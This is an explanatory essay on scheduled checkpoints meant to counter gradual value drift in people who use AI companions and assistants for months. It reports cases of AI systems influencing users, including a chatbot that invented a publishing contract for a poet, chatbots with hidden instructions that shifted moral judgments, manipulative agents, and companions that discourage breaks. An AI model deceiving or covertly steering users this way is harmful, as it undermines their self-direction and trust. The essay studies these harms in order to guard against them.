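# Scheduled reflective checkpoints in long-running AI use

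## Gradual value change and the idea of a scheduled checkpoint

A scheduled reflective checkpoint is a planned interruption in the ongoing use of an AI system, for a user to review that use or its effects on them. It can be a question that appears once a month, a second look at values the user wrote down earlier, or a pause before the next conversation. The idea responds to the possibility that people who spend months with an AI companion, adviser or recommender will come to care about different things without ever deciding to change.

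Value drift is a gradual change in a person's values, made of steps too small for them to notice or choose. It is not always bad. Friends, jobs and books also change people slowly, and which changes are legitimate is a separate question. A checkpoint adds a decision point, a moment when the person must choose whether to continue or change course. The main doubt is whether people will reconsider anything at a checkpoint or just dismiss it, as they learned to do with consent banners on websites.

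Joan, an invented user, uses one assistant for company, advice and reading suggestions. She opens it four times a day for 40 minutes each time, or 1,460 sessions and more than 970 hours a year. That is heavy use, but daily use is common. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day. In January, Joan sees two friends most weeks, takes her problems to them and reads mostly history. By December, she takes her problems to the assistant, sees the friends now and then, and reads what the assistant recommends. She thinks this suits her, and perhaps it does, but she did not decide on the change in any one session.

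### Why a cooling-off period does not help

A cooling-off period is a standard remedy in consumer law for decisions that people make too quickly. It gives them a fixed time after a decision to reverse it at little or no cost. Under European Union law, for example, a person who buys goods online generally has 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. This lets the buyer reconsider the purchase once the pressure of the sale has faded.

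A withdrawal period depends on a specific act with a date. The period runs from that date, and withdrawing reverses the act, so the buyer returns the goods and the seller refunds the money. Joan's year contains no comparable act. A 14-day period after her first session would have ended in January, when she had nothing to regret. A period after every session would give her 1,460 separate periods, each for a conversation she had no particular reason to take back. Cancelling her subscription in December would end her use of the assistant but would not restore the tastes and habits she had in January.

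### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Opting* (1984/85), which she later developed into *Big Decisions* (2006), provides terms for the difference between Joan and the online buyer. She starts from the idea that decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, suits medium-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics suits medium-sized objects. She argues that very big personal decisions need separate treatment, and she distinguishes three ways a person can go through one.

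Opting is the most deliberate. The person faces a choice that will change their core beliefs and desires and that would be prohibitively hard to undo. They know this, and they believe they have a real choice between viable alternatives. Afterwards the rejected option stays with them as a kind of shadow, against which they measure how their chosen life has turned out. One of her examples is Edward VIII giving up the throne to marry.

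Converting involves a change just as large, and converts are aware of it, but they do not believe that they are choosing. They typically feel that there is no other way, and they look back on their earlier life as wrong. Drifters, by contrast, know that they are making decisions but do not see any of them as big. It becomes clear only in retrospect that a series of small steps settled the shape of their lives. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people locked into a career or a marriage without ever having made a definite decision about it. She adds drug addiction as another case.

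A cooling-off period can help someone who is opting, if it starts before the point of no return. It may even catch a sudden conversion, since that usually happens at an identifiable time, although the convert will see little to reconsider. But a drifter never does anything that seems to call for a delay. Joan's case, if anything, goes a step beyond drifting as Ullmann-Margalit described it, because some of the change may involve no decisions, as when someone starts to find their friends a little more tiring than before.

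Her advice to people who face a big decision is to try to cut it into small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a post there. Drift has the same structure, but the careful couple are protected because they know what the steps lead to and expect to decide at the end of them. Joan's steps are also small and mostly reversible, but she has no set time for such a decision, and a checkpoint would give her one.

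A scheduled checkpoint would not remove another difficulty that Ullmann-Margalit raised, which is that someone who has come through a transformation judges it by the beliefs and desires it produced. She wrote this about opting, but it also holds for Joan, who reviews the year in December with the values she has by then.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies this vocabulary to AI. The illusion arises when people face what looks like a meaningful choice about their future while their capacity to make such a choice is weakening. Ji opens with the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over months, a chatbot praised the poems, then promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to a meeting place to sign it. No one came, because the chatbot had made it all up. Ji argues that AI systems can keep the outward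 signs of opting, such as a ranked list of paths and a person who accepts one, while the person is really converting or drifting, and that offering more options does not fix this.

Ji's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The guard is also an awkward model for value drift, because he eventually encountered a plain falsehood and Joan may never encounter one. Ji's converts are also "coercively moved", whereas Ullmann-Margalit's only feel compelled. The warning still applies to checkpoints themselves, because a screen with two buttons can look like a choice but may not offer a real one.

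### Evidence that people miss the shift

The best-known experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, a language model of the time, which the researchers had set to argue for one side or the other. The task took about six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 35% of the unaided writers said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The shift was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

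Few participants noticed the slant. Among people whose own view matched the assistant's, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people who held the opposite view. Yet those who disagreed with the assistant were less likely to think it had influenced their argument: about 20% thought so, compared with 34% of those who agreed with it.

In a follow-up published in March 2026, Mor Naaman, one of the 2023 authors, and his team tested more than 2,500 people on harder subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with a slanted assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of its suggestions. Roughly three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer about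 AI mistakes did not protect participants. Warnings worked better in the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), where warned participants copied less of an AI's bias in classification tasks, though in one of the three they still followed its wrong suggestions for as long as they had its help. Naaman's follow-up confirms the 2023 result on new topics, but it is not an independent check because it comes from the same group.

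People can make a decision about every sentence and still miss where the text is going. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after they had written with a slanted assistant, playing back a recording of the session as they talked. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The writers had largely stopped asking what they thought and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion in front of them, which is a much easier test to pass. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another saw on the replay that the post had left their original neutral stance but was untroubled, saying "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". The text drifted within a single paragraph through real decisions that were easy to reverse, and being able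 to reverse them was part of why the writers felt that nothing needed watching.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined moral judgments, which are closer to values than opinions about social media are. In the study, 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to shift their rating, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only about half of the participants had ratings low enough to be included in that comparison. Ratings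 of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

There are reasons for caution here. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move the same way when people simply answer again, though Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this explanation. Participants' views on punishing the same acts changed much less consistently, so "moral values" may be too broad a term for what shifted. Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed any influence, so the claim that they were unaware of it rests on their finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

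In these experiments the researchers built the push into the system. Akbulut and colleagues did not, and their study is closer to Joan's situation. They had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the assistant kept no personal information, one remembered earlier conversations, and one used a questionnaire that the person had filled in beforehand. With all three, people's sense of closeness to the assistant rose by about 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. By the end, participants were more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. Users of the first two versions also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but users of the questionnaire version did not. People whose assistant remembered earlier conversations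 increased their personal disclosures faster than the others, yet they did not describe their conversations as any more intimate.

The study had no group that went without AI, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice in a week. Multiplying 0.15 by Joan's 1,460 sessions would also be unjustified, because the rise may level off or reverse. None of these experiments followed people for much more than two weeks. They support the claim that small shifts occur and often go unnoticed. It is reasonable to worry that such shifts add up over a year, but that is still an extrapolation.

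Drift may not cause the discomfort that would prompt people to stop and think. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) argues that over a long relationship, an assistant's replies may depend more and more on past conversations and less on what the user has just written. This can feel like an improvement to the user because the assistant seems more familiar and attuned. The paper is about drift in the assistant, not in the user's values, and it presents no data for this argument. If the argument is right, though, Joan is least likely to question the arrangement when it has changed the most, so the prompt to question it has to come from outside.

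### The six parts of a checkpoint

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about professional work. It argues that AI decision support can shift its users' values without their awareness, and it recommends support for reflective practice and "choice frictions", features that slow a choice down. A scheduled checkpoint is a choice friction that occurs at set times. Anyone who builds one has to make six decisions.

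| Part | What it settles | One possible version for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule for when the checkpoint appears: a date, an amount of use or a detected change | The first Sunday of every month |
| Question | What the user has to consider | "Who did you go to for advice this month, and is that how you want it?" |
| Record | What the user sees about the past, such as a baseline record: a dated statement of their values and aims | Her note from January about friends and reading, beside her hours of use |
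| Options | The answers open to the user, and what each one changes | Carry on, shorten the sessions, or switch off the reading suggestions |
| Default | What happens if the user does nothing | The assistant carries on as before |
| Operator | The company that provides the AI service, and whether it or someone else runs the checkpoint | The company that sells her the assistant |

A cooling-off period starts on the date of purchase. Drift has no such date, so the designer has to choose one to trigger the checkpoint, and any choice will be somewhat arbitrary. When Joan opens the assistant on a Sunday morning in June, she finds her January note where the conversation would normally begin.

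Joan needs the note because her memory may have changed along with her views. The 2023 writing experiment provides slight evidence of this. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, so they asked participants at the end what they had thought at the start. Random assignment should have made the groups' starting opinions similar, but the opinions people remembered differed by about 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. If the memory of an opinion can change within six minutes, Joan's recollection in June of what she wanted in January is weak evidence. A note in her own words is better, although her views in June will still affect how she reads it.

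The default is almost the same as in consumer law. A buyer who lets the 14 days pass keeps the goods, and in the version in the table, Joan keeps the assistant as it is if she ignores the screen. A designer could instead have the assistant pause until she answers, so that ignoring the screen would leave her unable to use it. The operator writes the question and stores the record, and if Joan pays by subscription, it also has a financial interest in her choosing to continue.

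## Checkpoints in current laws, products and proposals

Several US states and China now require AI companions to interrupt their users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have added interruptions of their own. Most are much simpler than the monthly screen imagined for Joan. A disclosure reminder tells the user again that they are talking to an AI, and a break reminder suggests that they take a break. Neither includes a question about what the user cares about or whether that has changed. Anthropic's Reflect has the closest thing to such a question, but users see it only if they look for it.

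### Reminder intervals in US state laws

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Most of the laws define these as human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. As of September 2026, the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

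All twelve laws require operators to tell at least some users that they are talking to an AI, but they differ on how often operators must repeat the disclosure and to whom. The intervals in this table come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), except Hawaii's, which come from the act itself.

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
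| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No set interval | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Hawaii | No set interval | Every hour, or a label that stays on screen |

In June, MultiState gave the total as twelve but named only eleven states, when Hawaii's bill was still awaiting the governor's signature. He signed it on 14 July and it took effect immediately, so twelve is now correct. Of the three states whose laws are in force, only New York requires operators to repeat the reminder to adults.

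The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires an operator to disclose that a chatbot is artificially generated and not human, both at the beginning of the interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) gives the same intervals for the law as passed. In its findings, the legislature recognised that companion chatbots can hold long, personal conversations that "may influence user beliefs, feelings, and behaviors". That is close to a description of value drift, but the reminder only tells users that the chatbot is not human and does not ask them about their values.

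In California, an operator that knows a user is a minor must recommend a break every three hours, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), the hourly message to minors must also suggest a break, but an operator can avoid these interruptions by showing a permanent label instead. An earlier version of the bill would have required disclosures to users in general at least every three hours. A conference committee report from the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) records the change to an hourly rule for minors.

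These rules are still changing. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that California's governor had signed a set of bills to protect children online that include limits on chatbot sessions. New York followed in October with wider restrictions on how chatbots may behave with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August that Tobey and colleagues think may shape how the state enforces its law.

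For Joan, the length of the interval matters less than which time counts towards it. If each of her sessions counts as a separate interaction, under Washington's law she would see the opening disclosure 1,460 times a year but would never see the reminder that appears every three hours. Even if the operator added up her four 40-minute sessions each day, the total would be only two hours and 40 minutes. The laws are written for someone who talks to a chatbot all evening, but Joan's habits changed over a year of short conversations.

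A reminder to take a break does little good if the chatbot then urges the user to stay. For minors, Washington's bill requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from discouraging breaks, or from simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. The bill has no equivalent protection for adults.

### China's two-hour rule

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that do not involve such interaction. The measures would probably cover Joan's assistant, because she uses it for company as well as for reading suggestions.

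Article 18 requires two reminders with different triggers, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). When a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them, by a pop-up or something equally prominent, that an AI is generating the content. For every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind the user to watch how long they have been using the service.

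Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder as a duty towards dependent users only. City-Yuwa's full text supports the broader reading, that the duty is not limited to dependent users, as does Zhong (2026), *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article from the overseas edition of the People's Daily. According to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), the draft would have required a prompt to take a break after two hours. The final text requires only a reminder about time.

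The dependence rule is the closest that any of these laws comes to a checkpoint triggered by a change in the user. It requires the provider to notice signs of dependence, which may appear in someone who never talks for two hours at a stretch. But the resulting message is another disclosure reminder, so a user who has begun to organise their life around a companion is only told again that it is an AI.

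The Measures do more to protect users' ability to leave than to prompt reflection. Under Article 19, when any user asks to leave by voice, keyword or button, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Some platforms have gone further with children. Zhong found that several had introduced identity checks, and that some impose a mandatory break by blocking minors from logging in between 10 pm and 6 am.

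Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told Zhong that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not by themselves show that a platform has met its responsibilities. Yao said it also matters whether the product's design encourages people to keep talking and deepens their dependence, and whether the platform acts effectively once it finds a risk.

### The dispute over disclosure reminders

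The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that disclosure reminders could make matters worse. They say many users are drawn to chatbots partly because they know a machine will not judge them or gossip about them, whereas the laws seem to assume that people grow attached because they lose sight of what they are talking to. Reminding users who like talking to a machine could encourage them to confide more and so become more attached. It could also distress isolated users by pointing out that their main source of support is not a person.

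Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a human did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to do so.

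*Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and others, 2022) analysed 582 posts from a Reddit forum for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users had become emotionally dependent on it and felt that it had needs they had to look after. Since they were posting on a forum about a chatbot, they presumably knew that Replika was one, but knowing this had not prevented their attachment.

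Neither study tested a reminder, though. The experiment varied what people believed at the start of one interview, and the forum posts come from users who chose to write about their experiences. These studies do not show that a message every three hours deepens attachment or causes distress, though it plausibly could.

Supporters can answer that the reminders are for other people. Hawaii's legislature worried that minors might believe they were talking to a human or a sentient being. A child who believes that lacks the knowledge that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo take for granted. Supporters can also say that people have a right to know what they are talking to, even if it doesn't make them feel better. If operators could skip the reminders for lonely users, the rule would fail to protect the people a deceptive companion could exploit most easily.

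Yao Rong told Zhong that as conversations continue, a child may stop caring whether the other party is a machine and care more about getting a response. Yao Rong sees reminders and time limits as a way to hold platforms to their duty of care as that risk grows. But the same observation could be used to argue against reminders, since telling a child that the other party is a machine may have little effect once the child has stopped caring.

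The case for reminders is strongest when users are confused about whether the AI is human. This favours Hawaii's approach to adults, which requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be led to think the AI companion is human. The objection applies most strongly to China's dependence rule, because it directs the message at people who are already attached.

Joan knows that her assistant is an AI, and a disclosure reminder would not lead her to ask how much she wants to rely on it. But the concern about distress does apply to her checkpoint, because "Who did you go to for advice this month?" could be a painful question for someone who had nobody but their assistant.

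### What ChatGPT and Claude ask their users

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders that appear during long ChatGPT sessions. Its announcement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), shows a pop-up with the message "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not give an interval, and said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel natural and helpful.

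Neither button clearly accepts the suggested break. One declines it, and the other could be a comment on the reminder or on the conversation. A user who wants a break has to work out that they should close the window, which they could already do without the reminder.

The same announcement describes a change more related to values. When a user asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons instead of giving an answer. This could help someone who is, in Ullmann-Margalit's terms, opting, because they already know they face a big decision. It may not help someone who sees their partner a little less each month, because they may never ask the question.

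Reflect, which Anthropic launched in beta for its assistant Claude on 9 July 2026, covers a much longer period. Users can look back over 1, 3, 6 or 12 months of their chats, as Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) explains. Reflect shows the topics they raised, the kinds of task they worked on and when they use Claude most. It also periodically asks a question, such as what they would rather keep doing themselves even though Claude would be quicker, and users can talk through their answer with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* remarked that this uses Claude to help people decide when not to use Claude.

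This question about what the user wants to keep is better than asking whether it is time for a break, because the answer could change what the user does next. But it is about tasks, so it would more naturally lead Joan to think about her emails or her cooking than about her friends.

The larger weakness is that users have to start the recap themselves. According to Anthropic's help page *See your monthly recap*, Claude creates one only when the user goes to the Reflect page in the settings, so it does not arrive automatically every month. The user also needs to have Claude's memory feature switched on, and the page is not available in the mobile app. The recap therefore suits people who, unlike Joan, are already wondering about their use.

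If Joan did open the recap, she would see her busiest day, her peak hour, her number of conversations and a percentage breakdown of her topics. Sensitive or distressing topics never come first, and the recap gives no counts or percentages for them. This is considerate, but it leaves out how often Joan now takes her problems to the assistant, which would show her most clearly what has changed. Anthropic also doesn't describe any way to compare the recap with what the user said earlier that they wanted. The recap does suggest next steps, but the help page's examples are creating a skill or a project, which are ways to use Claude more effectively rather than to use it less.

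Claude's break reminders work separately from the recap. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* says that users choose how long they can use Claude in a day before a reminder appears. They can then stop using Claude, or snooze or dismiss the reminder. Because the reminder counts time across the whole day, it can catch a pattern like Joan's. If she set it to two hours, it would appear at the end of her third session.

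Users can also set quiet hours. If they open Claude during those hours, a message reminds them that they had set the time aside for something else, and they can choose "Continue" or come back later. Somewhat like Joan's January note, the message reminds users of an earlier decision, but it records only the timetable and not the reason for it.

The table compares these checkpoints on five of the six parts. It omits the sixth, the operator, because the company that provides the chatbot always runs the checkpoint.

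| Checkpoint | Trigger | Question or message | Record | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's law, for adults | Start of an interaction, then every three hours | This is not a human | None | None required | The conversation continues |
| China's time reminder | Every two hours of continuous use | Watch how long you have been using this | None required | None required | The conversation continues |
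| ChatGPT's pop-up | A long session | Is this a good time for a break? | None | "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful" | OpenAI does not say |
| Claude's break reminder | A daily amount of time that the user chooses | You have reached the time you set | The user's own setting | Stop, snooze or dismiss | No reminder unless the user sets one |
| Claude's recap | The user opens the page | A summary of use, with an occasional question | Up to 12 months of activity | Discuss the question, or set breaks and quiet hours | No recap |

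TikTok and Instagram have a related feature that lets users reset their recommendations, so that the system starts learning their tastes again. A reset is a decision with a real effect, but the user has to think of it, and it changes only the recommender. If Joan reset her reading suggestions in December, the recommender would lose what it had learned about her, but she would keep the tastes she had developed over the year, and the recommender would soon learn them again from what she read.

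YouTube also surveys viewers, asking them to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, as Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president there, explained in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). It counts the time they spent on a video as valued only if they give it four or five stars. These ratings give the recommender more information than clicks do, but each covers a single video, so a viewer whose interests have narrowed over a year could honestly have given every video five stars.

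### Proposals that go further

Some proposals come closer to asking people about their aims. Forethought, a research nonprofit, has sketched several tools that would use AI to support people's judgment. One is reflection scaffolding, an AI coach that asks questions to help a person think through a hard decision or what they want in general. Another is a recommender that checks in with its users about what they want from it. It could ask about a whole feed, whereas YouTube's survey covers one video. The recommender is the closest of Forethought's ideas to a scheduled checkpoint, because it would raise the question without waiting for the user to become uneasy.

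Researchers at Drexel University have proposed emotional check-ins that would ask users how they feel. These could reveal distress but might miss drift, since a user who has drifted can feel fine, as Joan does about her year. The "choice frictions" of Buijsman and colleagues could help a professional who is about to accept an AI's recommendation without thinking, but they work by slowing down a decision, and drift may happen without one.

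Forethought's "guardian angel" has the same limitation. This AI system would watch what a person is doing and warn them before they do something they would probably regret, such as sending an angry message. It could be very useful for preventing such mistakes. With Joan, it would have to decide which of her 1,460 sessions to warn her about, though none of them looks like a mistake on its own. To notice the change, it would need to compare several months of her conversations with what she had said in January that she wanted.

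## What separates reconsideration from a rubber stamp

On the first Sunday in December, Joan reads her January note, looks at her hours of use and chooses "Carry on". She may have thought about her friends and decided she prefers the year as it was, or she may have pressed whichever button would return her to her conversation. The operator's records would be the same either way, so anyone who designs or judges a checkpoint needs a standard for distinguishing the two.

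### The sensitivity standard

A review counts as reconsideration if its outcome depends on the person's reasons and could have been different, whereas a rubber stamp is an approval the person would have given whatever they were approving. To tell which one Joan gave, we have to ask how she would have answered after a different year. Suppose she had stopped visiting a sick brother without noticing, and that she would reject this change if she had the facts, time to think and nobody pressing her. If she would then have chosen something other than "Carry on", her actual answer depends on what happened and counts as reconsideration. If she would have carried on regardless, her answer is a rubber stamp, even if her actual year suited her.

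Joan's answer should also stay the same when only the wording changes. In *From Recommendation to Reflection*, Samkari and Eskridge ask whether decisions people make with AI support, in fields such as disaster response, match their core moral values. They cite moral psychology research showing that framing can affect whether people accept an outcome. If Joan would approve of "relying less on friends" but object to "seeing friends less", she is responding to the phrasing rather than to what happened during her year.

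The time people spend on the screen doesn't show that a checkpoint is sensitive. Joan could fondly reread her note for four minutes, never doubting that she would carry on, while someone else could notice within ten seconds that he no longer calls his brother, and change course. A high rate of "change" answers doesn't show sensitivity either. Imagine two checkpoints, each shown to 200 people. In each group, half have changed in ways they would reject on reflection, and half in ways they would endorse.

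| | Chose "change" among the 100 who would reject their drift | Chose "change" among the 100 who would endorse it | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| Checkpoint B | 30 | 2 | 16% |

Far more people change course at Checkpoint A, but their answers are unrelated to what happened to them. Perhaps the "change" button is bigger. Checkpoint B misses 70 of the people it should have helped, but it is the only one where anyone seems to have reconsidered. Real operators cannot sort their users like this in advance, so they need an experiment to measure sensitivity.

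### The argument for checkpoints, premise by premise

The case for checkpoints has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Drift has no decision point.
2. A scheduled checkpoint supplies one.
3. At that point, the person can judge the change.
4. So the change comes under the person's control.

Drift has some decision points, such as when a friend complains about a cancelled dinner or a subscription comes up for renewal. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed decided on every suggestion but never on the text as a whole. The premise that drift has no decision points holds if it means that nothing obliges a drifting person to decide about the accumulated change.

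A checkpoint leads to a decision only if its options have different results and the user pays attention to them. OpenAI's pop-up suggested a break but had no button that clearly accepted it, and a user who can only continue has nothing to decide. Even when a checkpoint does offer a choice, the user may not consider it.

To judge the change, Joan has to know that it happened and have some standard to judge it by. Her impressions of the assistant may not help her much in noticing it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked briefly with one of three commercial language models, each acting as a thinking partner that was supposed to be non-directive. Compared with a control group that saw only fixed AI-generated considerations, they moved 0.31 to 0.43 scale points towards personal focus, mainly by giving more weight to self-enhancement, which covers values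 such as achievement and power. How they perceived the model did not predict who moved. So even if Joan finds her assistant perfectly neutral, that would be weak evidence about whether it had influenced her.

By the next phase of that experiment, the difference from the control group had shrunk to near zero. This is a reason not to treat every measured shift as the start of drift. It also means Joan might answer a checkpoint differently right after a conversation than after doing something else.

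Even a sound judgment does not give her control by itself. In December she might decide that she wants her friends back, but they may have made other plans for their weekends, or she may now find company tiring. She gains control only if her answer changes what the assistant does or what she does next. Even then, the argument shows only that she gains some control over whether the change continues.

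### When the judge has drifted

A deeper objection to the premise that Joan can judge the change builds on Ullmann-Margalit's point that transformed people judge by their new values. If the year made Joan care less about company, it also made her less likely to mind having less of it. If a different assistant had made her more ambitious or more devout, she would also have reached December with values that suited the life she had, and she would have approved. Her approval is then a product of the drift, and it fails the sensitivity standard because she would have approved wherever she ended up.

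Asking her to think harder would not solve this, because she would only apply the same altered values more thoroughly. She might approve of the change most warmly when her values had drifted furthest. A checkpoint could then be worse than none, because the operator could cite her answer as proof that she had chosen the change.

Users sometimes approve of AI conversations that could undermine their self-direction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that were not authentically theirs, or actions that went against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects received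 a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A thumbs-up is a quick verdict on one exchange from someone who chose to give it, so it is weaker evidence than a considered answer about a year of use. Still, the result is a reason not to treat satisfaction as endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of a value or of how they came to hold it.

The same study also gives reason to think the objection has limits. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had kept enough of their own standards to reject what they had done. Joan may care less about company by December but still hate letting people down, which can give her a reason to object to the change. The shifts in moral judgment that Teng and colleagues measured also fell short of replacing a person's outlook.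 The objection is strongest when drift has changed the values a person would use to judge that drift.

The argument would also rule out too much if it had no limits. Joan's January values came from her parents, her jobs and books she happened to pick up, and she did not choose most of those influences either. If any outside influence were enough to disqualify her as a judge, nobody could judge their own values. Supporters of checkpoints need a way to tell which influences matter, or evidence that does not depend entirely on what Joan thinks in December.

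### Asking about the process, the past or someone else

One way to get such evidence is to ask how the change came about, not whether Joan likes the result. Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin tied authenticity to a person's attitude to their own motives, for instance whether they endorse them wholeheartedly. Buijsman and colleagues object that this assumes the person came by their present values authentically, which is in doubt in Joan's case. They draw instead on John Christman's historical account of autonomy, in which a value is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it when they reflected, free of distorting influences, on how it had developed. Joan might be happy to see her friends less, yet object on learning that the assistant had steered her away from them.

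*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers some evidence that people can use information about how they are being influenced. Participants talked to a manipulative AI agent, and some saw an interface that disclosed its tactics. The disclosures significantly reduced how far people's beliefs shifted. They also lowered ratings of how ethical the agent was by 0.85 standard deviations and how capable it was by 0.52. But every participant met a manipulative agent, so the study doesn't show whether disclosures would also make people distrust an honest one. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups. If learning about influence makes people suspicious of everything, they will reject good changes along with bad ones.

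Joan's case is also harder than the experiment. There may have been no tactics to disclose, since she may simply have spent many evenings with a convenient assistant. She would also judge the process by the values she has now. If a year of friendly conversation has convinced her that the assistant's influence is good for her, she may approve of that influence as readily as she approves of its results. Christman correctly identifies this problem when he requires reflection to be free of distortion, but a checkpoint cannot guarantee that it is.

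An earlier record avoids part of the problem, because Joan wrote her January note before the year's changes. She should compare her current view with that note rather than with last month's answer, since she could approve twelve small changes without ever approving of their total. The note can show her that she has changed, and perhaps remind her why she once cared, but it can't show that the change was a mistake. When she wrote it, she had less experience of the life she was judging, and nothing gives her January view permanent authority over her December one.

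Another person can notice things that Joan and her note both miss, such as that she has become short-tempered or talks about little else. Her friends haven't spent the year with her assistant, although they may have assistants of their own. But they also have an interest in the answer, since a friend who misses her may dislike the change however well she chose it. The people best placed to comment are also the ones she now seldom sees. Their opinions are useful evidence for Joan, but letting them decide would just move control from the assistant to them.

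The assistant is a poor substitute for this outside view. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras (2026)* describes interviews in which 20 people compared two charts of their values, one based on their own survey answers and one inferred by an AI. Five preferred the AI's version. They may have been right, since a survey captures anyone's values only roughly, and the AI's ratings were within one point of people's own about 64% of the time. But if Joan accepts her assistant's description of her, she loses the independent evidence she was looking for.

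The question about process bears more directly than the other kinds of evidence on whether Joan should accept the change. It works best alongside the note, which shows her what needs explaining. She can then ask whether she accepts the explanation. If someone who knows her well reaches the same view for different reasons, she has better grounds for it than her own satisfaction.

### Legitimate change and the risk of blocking it

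In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the researcher Nora Ammann calls a value change illegitimate when the person cannot determine and correct its course, or when something significantly impedes their ability to do so. This account puts less weight on the person's verdict and more on what they were able to do while they were changing. Someone could be delighted with an illegitimate change or regret a legitimate one, as people sometimes regret a career they chose freely.

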